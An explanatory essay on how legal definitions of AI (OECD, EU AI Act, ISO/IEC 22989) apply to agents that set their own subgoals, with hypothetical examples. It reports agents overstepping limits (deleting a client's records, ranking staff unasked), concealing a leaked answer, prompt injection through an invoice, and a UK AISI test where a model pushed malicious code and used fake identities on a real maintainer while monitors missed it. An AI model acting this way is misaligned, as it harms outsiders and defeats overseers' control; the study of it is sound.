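# Legal Definitions of AI and Agents That Set Their Own Subgoals

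## What a legal definition of AI does

A legal definition of artificial intelligence is the clause in a statute, regulation or international recommendation that determines which machines and programs the rest of the text applies to. Bills in the US Congress have mentioned artificial intelligence since the 1970s, but the first legal definition there came in 2018, in a defense act, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital program. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income democracies, adopted a definition that many governments later used, and in 2024 the European Union enacted its AI Act, the most prominent AI law. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) surveyed one hundred legal and policy texts from 62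 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would count a dollar-store calculator as AI, and another third had no definition.

Drafters settled much of this wording before AI agents came into wide use. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions with little human involvement between steps, usually with software tools such as a web browser or a company's payment system. It sets its own subgoals for a task and may pass some of them to other agents. Several definitions describe AI as a machine that pursues objectives set by people, which raises the question of whether they still cover agents. How much this matters depends on which legal outcomes depend on the definition and which follow from other rules regardless of it.

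### Scope, duties and liability

Scope, duties and liability are easy to confuse. Scope is whether a statute covers a system, duties are what the statute requires and of whom, and liability is who pays when the system does harm. A definition of AI directly affects scope, and it affects duties and liability only through scope.

Suppose a warehouse stores vaccines for several clinics and uses an AI agent to run its cooling. The manager tells the agent to cut the electricity bill. The agent works out that power costs most between five and nine in the evening and, without being told to, switches the compressors off for those hours. One room warms up and a batch of vaccine spoils. Suppose also that the country has an AI statute that requires companies to assess the risks of an AI system before using it to store medicines, have a trained person watch over it, and report accidents to a regulator.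 However careless the warehouse was, it owes these duties, and the regulator can fine it for neglecting them, only if the agent meets the statute's definition of AI.

The clinics can sue whether or not the agent meets the statute's definition of AI. One clinic has a contract in which the warehouse promised to keep the room between two and eight degrees, and the warehouse broke that promise whatever software ran the compressors. Another clinic owned some of the vaccine but had no contract with the warehouse. It can sue for negligence, a breach of the general duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, and argue that a careful company would have set a temperature limit that the agent could not override. Neither court has to decide whether the agent is AI, but the statute can help a negligence claim if it applies, because some courts treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence,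 or as negligence in itself.

Courts and regulators have already applied laws to AI that do not depend on a definition of it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted the developers of an AI app of producing obscene materials. The court blamed the developers rather than the company behind the underlying model because it found that the components around the model had elicited the content. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT over the personal data in its training set. It acted under the EU's general privacy regulation, more than a year before the AI Act came into force.

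What a company must do may also depend on terms other than the definition of AI. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, defined an AI system very broadly, but its main duties concerned only "high-risk" systems, meaning those that carry weight in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or health care. In the closing essay of the handbook that Garcia, Tursman and colleagues edited, Nicholas Garcia argues that terms like "high-risk" often determine who is covered and when obligations begin. He also suggests that some laws would do better to leave AI undefined and regulate the harm directly, since discrimination, unsafe products and deception all existed before AI did. However, such a law cannot require anything specific to AI, such as testing a model in advance.

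### The terms, in one example

An *objective* is what people build, train or tell a system to achieve, which in the warehouse was a smaller electricity bill. A *subgoal* is an intermediate aim that the system chooses for itself in order to reach an objective, such as keeping the compressors off in the evening. The computer scientist Margaret Mitchell, a contributor to the handbook, gives the everyday example of a system that is asked for a sandwich and may set itself the aims of getting bread out of the refrigerator and cutting it. The terms differ in who chose the aim, not in how important it is. The warehouse system's subgoal ruined the vaccine even though its objective was harmless.

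The remaining terms, for people and companies, come from the EU AI Act. A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. US laws usually call this party the developer. A *deployer* is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The warehouse is a deployer, and the company that sold it the agent is a provider. Most agents run on a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and that other companies build into their products, so the model often has a separate provider.

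The *intended purpose* of a system is the use for which its provider intends it, which is different from an objective. If the seller markets the agent for managing refrigeration in food warehouses, that is its intended purpose. The purpose was set before the manager mentioned the electricity bill, and it stays the same whatever subgoals the agent adopts that evening.

### Why objectives appear in the definitions

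Most lawmakers define AI without mentioning objectives. Weitzel found the idea in 33 percent of the texts, compared with 54 percent for autonomy or decision making and 46 percent for learning. Definitions that do mention objectives take the idea from a textbook. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most official definitions trace back to a handful of sources, above all *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and a 2019 paper in which an OECD expert group scoped the organization's AI principles.

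Russell and Norvig built their account of the field around the agent, a term they use much more broadly than lawyers and software companies now do. They define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, includes people, corporations and thermostats as examples. They call the agents that do better rational. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook's first edition, say as a first approximation that the right action is the one that makes the agent most successful. Applying this definition requires a separate measure of success.

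In most AI work, the designer has supplied the objective. Russell calls this the standard model, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." The designer of a route planner specifies a destination and a quantity to minimize, such as travel time, and the program searches for the route that minimizes it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function that scores outcomes, and the system learns the behavior that earns the highest expected total over time. Russell traces this division of labor to Aristotle, who held that people take the end as given and deliberate about the means.

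The OECD's *How artificial intelligence works* describes the same structure. Sensors collect data, an "operational logic" interprets the data for a given set of objectives, and actuators, which may be machines or people, change the environment accordingly. The OECD's 2019 definition made the source of the objectives explicit with the words "for a given set of human-defined objectives" (the human-defined clause). This clause describes the textbook's standard model.

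The standard model always left the choice of means to the machine. A route planner picks every turn itself, and people still regard its objective as a human one. On this view, a subgoal is one more means, though longer and less predictable than a turn. Russell thinks the standard model is failing, but the danger he describes is a capable machine pursuing a fixed objective that people specified badly. That danger doesn't require a machine that "spontaneously generates its own objectives." The warehouse is a small example, since the manager asked for a lower bill and forgot to mention the vaccine.

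### Four families of definition

Adams and colleagues sort the definitions in existing and proposed laws, mostly American, into four families, each descended from a founding text.

The oldest text is section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act of 2018. It gives five alternative descriptions of artificial intelligence, which together cover almost any intelligent system. One of them, which the handbook traces to Russell and Norvig, is a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and acting. Later US laws often adopt the section 238(g) definition by referring to it.

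Definitions in the OECD family identify an "AI system" by its ability to turn inputs into outputs, such as predictions or decisions, in pursuit of objectives and with some degree of autonomy. The family includes the EU AI Act's definition and those of several US states.

The "automated decision system" family of definitions goes back to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US bill that never became law. The bill's definition covers any computational process that makes a decision affecting consumers, or helps a person make one, regardless of its technique or objectives.

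The newest family of definitions, "general-purpose AI", starts from the EU AI Act's definition of a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own systems. These definitions are aimed at the companies that make the underlying models.

The families mix freely. The EU AI Act has an OECD-style definition of a system alongside its own definition of a general-purpose model.

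Legal definitions of AI also spread by copying. In interviews and background conversations with legislative staff, Adams and colleagues repeatedly found the same wording in laws with very different aims. Drafters reused definitions whole, altered them slightly or combined them, with little awareness of the assumptions built into them. The copying is clear from the texts, but the handbook doesn't count how often it happens, and the claim about inattention rests on the editors' impression. The 2018 defense definition was usefully broad for coordinating a huge department and justifying its AI budget, but a regulation that borrows it imposes duties on everything that broad definition covers. The federal definition of 2020, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, adopted the OECD's 2019 wording. Presidents Biden and Trump together used it in six executive orders from 2023 to 2025,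 even though the OECD revised its own text in November 2023.

The OECD also makes a case for copying when explaining that revision, arguing that rules can work together across borders if governments share one definition. Sun and colleagues accept that the convergence has brought some international harmony, but add that it has also spread the ambiguities of the original definitions.

The human-defined clause also spread this way. It remains in US federal law and some New York statutes. The OECD replaced it with "explicit or implicit objectives", partly on the ground that some systems can learn new objectives, and the EU and several US states use the newer wording. Contributors to the handbook disagree about which text is better. Nathan Walker, writing on the 2020 federal act, holds that the old clause fails to account for agents designed to form their own intentions, and Christine Custis doubts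 that objectives will always be human-defined once agents are common. Mitchell argues that a person still sets the goal from which a system derives its own, and that the OECD's revision removed that person from the definition. If Mitchell is right about the facts, the warehouse's agent was pursuing a human-defined objective all along and the old clause covers it.

The newer wording may not solve the problem either. The assumption that a person decided what the system would do can also appear elsewhere in a law, for example in an intended purpose that the provider fixes in advance, or in a division of duties between a provider who designs the system and a deployer who supervises it. It is still unsettled whether agents that set their own subgoals fall outside any of these definitions and whether, for those that are covered, the duties and the bill for the spoiled vaccine still fall on someone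 who could have prevented the loss.

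## Who sets the objectives of an AI agent

The warehouse's cooling agent took one instruction from one manager, so it is fairly easy to say whose objective it pursued. The agents that companies buy for office work usually take their objectives from several sources, and people wrote only some of those objectives. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) proposes a definition that allows for this. It requires an agent to change its surroundings in ways that others can observe, track the state of those surroundings, and pursue objectives through several planned steps, but the objectives may be "externally specified or internally generated."

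### The example: a firm cuts its bill

Suppose a firm spends $50,000 a month on software subscriptions and cloud storage. On Monday its operations manager tells an AI agent to cut that bill by 20% by Friday. The firm bought the agent from a software company, the *agent builder*, which built it by connecting a general-purpose AI model to tools for managing subscriptions, user accounts and storage. Another company, the *model developer*, trained the model and sells access to it.

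The agent has to find $10,000 in savings. It saves $4,000 by canceling duplicate subscriptions, and then the easy savings run out. The agent decides by itself to rank the firm's employees by productivity, counting the documents, messages and code changes each one produced. It withdraws software licenses from the thirty lowest, which saves another $4,500. For the last $1,500, it looks for storage that nobody needs. It finds a storage volume, in effect a rented disk, that nobody has opened for fourteen months, judges it unused and deletes it. The volume held a client's records. On Friday the manager gets a short report with the new total.

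The parties are the model developer, the agent builder, the firm, the employees and the client. The manager knew the task but not the steps. The agent builder knew the firm was a customer but not what the firm asked for that Monday, and the model developer may never have heard of the firm. The employees did not know about the ranking, and the client may not have known that the firm used an agent. In the EU AI Act's terms, the model developer is the provider of a model, the agent builder is the provider of a system, and the firm is the deployer.

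### Where the agent's aims come from

The agent's earliest aims come from training, before the firm buys it. The model developer's staff choose the training data and write the rules that determine which attempts at a task count as successes. The model acquires habits from this scoring that nobody wrote, and the staff learn about them mostly by testing. One such habit may be to put finishing the task above nearly everything else. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, suspect that training can favor models whose reasoning leans toward whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and they call their evidence indirect because they lacked details of the training. If they are right, every firm that uses such a model also gets a general aim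 that nobody specified.

The agent builder's standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, come next. The model receives them at the start of every job, before anything the customer types. The builder of this agent might have told it to look for savings, keep a log and respect the notice periods in contracts. Someone at the builder wrote these instructions and presumably reviewed them, but customers often never see them.

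The builder also chose the agent's tools, and so decided what it could reach. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, includes the designers who specified access permissions among those responsible when an AI system built into military planning goes wrong, along with the commanders who set the terms of use and the institutions that set up the oversight. Permissions limit which subgoals an agent can carry out, though they aren't objectives themselves. If the firm's agent had been permitted to read storage but not to delete it, it could only have recommended the deletion.

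The manager wrote the agent's task in one sentence, and it is the only one of the agent's aims that the firm put into words. The sentence includes a number and a deadline but leaves out everything the manager took for granted, such as that the firm keeps its clients' records. A careful new employee would have known these limits from experience or asked about them.

From this point on, the model usually writes the objectives. It writes a plan in ordinary language, takes a step, reads the result and revises the plan. It added the ranking of employees at this stage, after the easy savings had run out. Whether a person saw the ranking depends on the product and its settings. Some agents show the plan and wait for approval, while others only keep a log, which the manager could open but has no particular reason to. Not every product sold as an agent plans this way. CSIS compared leading vendors'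 definitions and found that they all required some autonomy but varied on everything else, including whether the system must break a request into subtasks.

On a long job the agent also writes notes to itself. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. The summary, which probably nobody at the firm reads, restates what the agent is trying to do and can turn a guess into a fact. Suppose that on Wednesday the agent finds that nobody has opened the volume for fourteen months. If Thursday's summary reads only "unused, safe to delete," the agent no longer has the observation behind that conclusion.

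The agent may also split up the job. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally uses "agentic AI" for systems in which several coordinated agents break down tasks, delegate them and work over long periods with little supervision. The firm's agent could assign the user accounts to one sub-agent and the removal of unused storage volumes to another. The agent would write these tasks itself, and if it did not copy the manager's words into them, the storage sub-agent would have no information that the purpose was to save money or that the firm had clients. Removing volumes would be its whole objective, although the manager never mentioned storage volumes.

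Finally, some of what an agent reads while it works contains instructions. A language model receives the manager's task, a web page and a supplier's invoice all as text, and it does not always distinguish instructions from information. A dishonest supplier could exploit this through prompt injection, for example by hiding a line in an invoice that tells AI agents to renew at a higher price. An agent that followed the line would be pursuing an aim set by someone outside the firm, and perhaps nobody at the firm would ever see it. Other agents can also write such instructions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* on a test in July 2026 describes an agent that left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found the material and used it.

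### Subgoals that serve the objective and subgoals that depart from it

A subgoal serves a human objective if achieving it would bring the objective closer. Both of the agent's harmful subgoals meet this test. Withdrawing the licenses and deleting the volume each lowered the bill, and the agent chose them for that reason. It was wrong about the volume, but deleting it still served the objective. Obeying the supplier's invoice would have departed from the objective, because the renewal raises the bill. So would spending the week tidying the firm's file names, though that would have done no harm.

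This test uses the objective as the manager stated it. The manager also wanted to keep the client, and the deletion was disastrous for that goal. The distinction still matters for any legal definition that asks who set the objective, because a chain of reasons links the deletion to the manager's target, but no such chain links the supplier's hidden instruction to the manager.

An AI agent can appear to rebel while still pursuing its assigned task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a real-world case involving matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's code change, the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to force them to accept it. Anthropic's account does not indicate that anyone had asked for the attack.

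Even an agent that conceals what it did may be pursuing the objective its user set. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the report that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, describes an earlier version of the model that accidentally found forbidden answers through an overly broad database query. It submitted the leaked value and widened the stated margin of error to make the answer look less suspicious. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that such episodes were attempts to solve the user's task by unwanted means, not to pursue hidden goals. It did not see this or similar behavior in the final version.

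### The attack on a real software project

The best-documented case of a harmful subgoal comes from UK AISI's testing. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated company network. The institute left internet access on and turned off the filters that developers use to block misuse, to measure the models' full ability. In ten runs the agents acted against real people and organizations, 19 times in all. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

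In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

People at UK AISI set the objective, which was to solve the challenge. The institute didn't tell the agent to deceive anyone, but it also didn't forbid deception, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a setup mistake made the task look impossible without going beyond its limits. UK AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, since the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. No one was watching the runs live, but the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a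 test machine and ended all the runs within an hour. The institute concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task, so the subgoal of deceiving the maintainer served the objective.

One remaining possible excuse was that Mythos 5 had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It had referred to its targets as "personas," as if they were characters in the exercise. If it was mistaken, better information should have stopped it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced the institute's attempt to find out. The investigation concerned alignment, which the institute defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits.

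Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the most serious run from just before the model submitted its code. They edited the summary the model was working from to remove the words "persona" and "sim," which had wrongly described real people as simulated. Then they added between zero and sixteen clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued for up to 50 turns while another program made up the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the real internet. They did this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they stopped the model and asked it directly about the maintainer.

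With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all sixteen, it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 31%. The researchers also point out that operators would normally put such a limit in the task or the standing instructions, not in the model's own notes, so an ordinary prohibition might work better or worse.

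The same mismatch appeared in most of the other models in the replay. Six of seven frequently attacked after the point where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of the mismatch depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, clear evidence of the mismatch remained for three models, all from Anthropic.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. The most common, in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Every reason the researchers judged invalid pointed toward a simulated target, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. The firm's agent would be doing the same if it treated fourteen months without access as proof that a volume is worthless because that conclusion let it reduce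 the bill.

This weakens the safeguard of having a person or a program read the agent's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring system, which reviews the record afterward, would probably have missed another incident because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In the replay, the models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

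### How often agents adopt harmful subgoals

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios with the help of an automated pipeline. Each scenario gave a model a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers ran eight models through the scenarios two to five times each and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

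| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
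| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because something blocked it, so its zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text before its run was over, and the researchers think its rate could be higher in longer runs. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly noted in its reasoning that its tool responses were made up, and it might act differently on a real network. Its attacks still went beyond the task's limits.

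The low rates of Anthropic's newer models may reflect better training or better detection of tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models considered this far more often. The researchers say they cannot separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

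None of these figures is a rate for ordinary office work. The scenarios gave models hard hacking problems after repeated failure, when harmful shortcuts are most tempting, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far the results carry over to other settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how rare the severe cases are. It describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, mainly from the company's own testing and training, that found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems, and no others as serious. All four came from hacking tests by the same evaluation partner, in which Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. The scan looked for signs of internet access, so it could not have caught an agent that deleted the wrong files on a company's own disk.

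Deletion of that kind is closer to what Anthropic measures in a test of destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The improvement is large but may be weak evidence about other kinds of subgoal. Mythos 5, a later model in the same line as Mythos Preview, had the worst record in UK AISI's scenarios.

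There is less evidence of agents abandoning the assigned objective. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. A model that did so would have clearly departed from the objective, working against the task while appearing to do it. The researchers found no confirmed case of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the assigned work. A refusal also departs from the objective, but the person who gave the task finds out right away, whereas the firm's manager never found out about the ranking or the deletion.

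## The OECD and ISO definitions

The OECD's 2023 revision removed the human-defined clause from its 2019 definition. A joint 2022 technical standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) still has it. The difference matters for an agent like the one that ranked the firm's employees, because no person chose ranking them as an aim.

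### The wording of 2019 and 2023

The OECD's earlier definition of AI dates from 22 May 2019 and is part of its Recommendation on AI, which is not legally binding. According to the commentaries by Custis, Walker and colleagues in the Aspen Digital handbook, the new wording appeared on 8 November 2023 and entered the revised Recommendation on 3 May 2024, so Walker calls it the 2024 definition. Both definitions start from "a machine-based system" but differ in nearly every phrase after that.

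| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| Surroundings | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
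| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The member countries had to report on the Recommendation within five years and decided to revise the definition first. The OECD said it wanted the definition to fit generative AI and align with rules that the European Union and Japan were preparing.

The definition uses "infers" to emphasize the role of input, which can be rules or data and can come from people or machines. An agent gets much of its input from machines, including the summaries it writes for itself. The word "content" makes clear that the definition covers systems that write text or make images, although the OECD regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" implied that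 virtual environments are not real. Actions in virtual environments can have real consequences. The storage volume existed only as data on a rented machine, but deleting it destroyed actual records.

The OECD was concerned that readers would take "varying levels" of autonomy to describe one system whose autonomy changes over time, when it meant that systems differ from each other. Many agents now do change in this way, since a user can approve every step one day and let the same agent run alone the next. This does not exclude them from the definition, because the sentence on autonomy sets no minimum level. "Adaptiveness" refers to systems that keep changing after release, such as a voice recognition system that adjusts to its owner.

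When the OECD rewrote that row, it also removed the word "designed", and its explanation does not discuss the change. "Designed" and "human-defined" were the only signs in the 2019 text that people make these systems.

### Why "human-defined" was removed

The OECD's reason was that some systems have objectives that nobody wrote into them. Its first example is a self-driving car. Engineers program the car to obey traffic rules, but they do not program in the purpose of those rules, which is to protect lives. Its second is ChatGPT, whose developers did not program its objectives directly. The model acquired them partly by imitating human-written text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer.

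The OECD (2024) sorts objectives into four kinds, which may overlap in one system, in an explanatory memorandum published on 5 March of that year. Some are explicit and human-defined, encoded directly by the developer, as in a game-playing program with a formula for winning. Others are implicit in rules. A driving system may have a rule to stop at a red light, for example, but not the designer's underlying aim of safety. A language model's objectives are implicit in its training data, and the OECD's *What is AI?* (2024), a summary of the memorandum, adds that the engineer may not know what they are. Objectives of the fourth kind are not fully known in advance, as when a recommender system gradually learns what its user likes. The memorandum also notes that a user's prompt can supplement the objectives set at the design stage.

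The firm's cost-cutting agent had several of these kinds of objectives at once. The manager's instruction to cut the bill by 20% was a prompt. The model's tendency to finish a task almost regardless of the consequences, if it came from training, was an implicit objective, even though people wrote the explicit scoring rules that produced it.

The ranking of employees is harder to place on the OECD's list. It did not come from a rule, the training data or a preference the agent had learned from the manager. It was not implicit in the ordinary sense either, because the agent may have written it in plain English in its plan. The agent's instruction to a sub-agent to remove unused storage volumes is likewise an explicit objective that a machine defined, but the only explicit objectives on the OECD's list are defined by humans.

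This gap is in the memorandum's list, not in the definition. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the OECD recognizes that some systems "develop implicit sub-objectives", which fairly describes the ranking if "implicit" means that no person specified it. In any case, every objective is either explicit or implicit, so the 2023 clause cannot exclude a system because of where its objectives came from, and it does little to distinguish AI from other software. That distinction now depends mostly on the word "infers".

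### Tracing every objective to a person

The OECD removed the reference to people from its definition, but it maintains in the memorandum that the setting of a system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began the system's development, even if the objectives are implicit. It then acknowledges that some systems develop sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems.

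The two statements are compatible if tracing means following a chain of causes. In the firm's case, the chain runs from the storage sub-agent through the main agent to the manager and to the agent builder, whose staff decided to build the agent. Every such chain ends with a person, because a person began the development of every AI system. That would remain true if one AI system wrote the code for another, because a person began the development of the first.

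The OECD's claim is safe, but it does not establish very much. It traces an agent's objectives to the person who began the system's development. In the example, that is someone at the agent builder or the model developer who knew nothing about the firm's bill, not the manager whose request started the week's work. Starting the development also does not mean knowing the objectives, as the OECD's own remark about training data shows. The supplier's invoice with a hidden instruction is a harder case. If the agent obeyed the instruction, the OECD would trace the objective to the people who built an agent that follows such instructions, although a dishonest supplier wrote it.

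This is also how the OECD could drop the old clause and still insist that objectives have a human source. The 2019 text required a person to have defined the system's objectives, which means deciding their content. The memorandum asserts only that a person began the system's development, which may settle very little about what the system will later pursue.

The OECD says that its definition deliberately leaves out liability and responsibility, which "ultimately rests with humans", and that each country remains free to regulate them as it chooses. It does not specify which humans. A clinic or a client that sued a developer could not rely on the memorandum for attribution, the legal step that treats a system's act as the act of a particular person or company.

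### Mitchell's objections

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the 2023 revision made the definition worse. In her commentary in the handbook, she first asks what an implicit objective is. In machine learning, "objective" often refers to an objective function, a formula that a model is trained to maximize or minimize, and developers generally write it down explicitly. If the OECD meant that, "implicit" is a strange word to add. Mitchell suggests that the term may instead refer to the aims a system sets for itself on the way to a human goal, as in her sandwich example, or possibly to something else.

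The memorandum mostly answers Mitchell's question. By implicit objectives the OECD mainly means purposes embedded in rules or training data, though the term also covers a system's own sub-objectives. But Mitchell, an expert in the field, could not get this meaning from the definition alone. Her question is still fair, because legislatures copy the definition without the memorandum. Christine Custis, who wrote the handbook's commentary on the 2019 text, expects courts to apply the statute before them, not necessarily the OECD's language.

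Mitchell also objects that the revision gives AI "a kind of mystique", as if it existed apart from the people who make it. The OECD agrees that there is a person behind every system, but disagrees with her about whether the definition should mention that person. Mitchell's position seems better for a general reader, but the OECD's version is easier to apply as law, because a regulator may have to prove every condition in a legal definition and a company can dispute each one. It would be difficult to prove that a person defined a language model's objectives if its own engineers don't know what those objectives are. This is probably the strongest reason for the change, though the OECD did not give it.

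Nathan Walker proposes a compromise for the US federal definition, which still has the 2019 wording. He would change it to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", which keeps people in the text but allows for subgoals. The ranking of employees would then count as indirectly human-defined, through the manager's target. Custis's commentary contains a harder case, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which AI models help train another model according to principles that people wrote. She suggests that principles are at least one level more abstract than objectives. Courts would have to decide how far removed a person can be before "indirect" no longer applies, so that word might need as much explanation as "implicit" does.

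Mitchell also objects to the word "infers", which suggests thinking to most readers. She argues that it leaves out systems that don't use machine learning, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The OECD uses Deep Blue to show that the word does cover such systems. Engineers supplied the rules of chess, but Deep Blue's good moves came largely from its ability to reason about future positions. In the memorandum, inference usually means producing an output from an input, regardless of how the system was built, but it also includes deriving the model.

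She also points out that an ordinary weather forecasting program, which calculates from the equations of physics, meets the definition, although hardly anyone would call it AI. The OECD accepts a wide definition and expects lawmakers to add criteria that narrow it for particular uses.

### Agents in the OECD's own terms

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published by the OECD on 13 February 2026, compares definitions of agents with the elements of the 2023 text. Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto of the OECD's AI division collected the definitions. According to PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, all 18 sources mentioned objectives and outputs, and the outputs were usually actions. Autonomy was also a standard feature. Adaptiveness and influence on the environment were frequent but not universal. The sources often left inference unstated, and only four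 mentioned data or input.

Aranda and Sugimoto treat agents as AI systems with some additional features, and their comparison gives no sign that agents fall outside the definition. However, the agreement on objectives does not establish who sets them. The paper's distinction between autonomy and agency is more relevant to that question. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, which a thermostat has. Agency involves formulating goals independently, reasoning over a long period and adapting a strategy. The 2023 definition mentions autonomy but not agency. It covers systems whether or not they form their own goals, so a lawmaker who wanted special duties for those that do would need a further term.

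The paper also sets out four levels of what it calls action autonomy. At the lowest, the system only makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act on them. At the next, it proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves. A system with medium autonomy acts unless someone stops it, and at the highest level it acts with no human involvement. These levels describe who controls the actions, not who chose the aims. An agent that needed approval for every step could still have come up with the ranking of employees, although the manager would have had a chance to see it and refuse.

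Definitions that start from the software industry have a similar limit. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of official and corporate definitions of agentic AI, finds technical errors in all of them and describes a "definitional gap". It offers its own definition, drawn from the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. Under this definition, a system pursues "defined goals" and needs little human intervention "once objectives are set". The wording assumes that somebody sets objectives at the start but does not specify who, which places it between the two OECD texts on this point.

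### The definition in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, was published in July 2022. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives", the same phrase the OECD used in its 2019 definition. Its list of outputs includes content, which the OECD added to its own definition more than a year later.

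Other entries in the standard make the clause harder to interpret. The standard defines an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and "takes actions to achieve its goals". This entry does not mention people or say that an AI agent is a kind of AI system. The standard also uses "autonomy" in a much stronger sense than the OECD does, to mean that a system can change its own goal or its intended field of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A note to the definition of an AI system therefore refers to varying levels of *automation*, which means only that a system works without human intervention under specified conditions.

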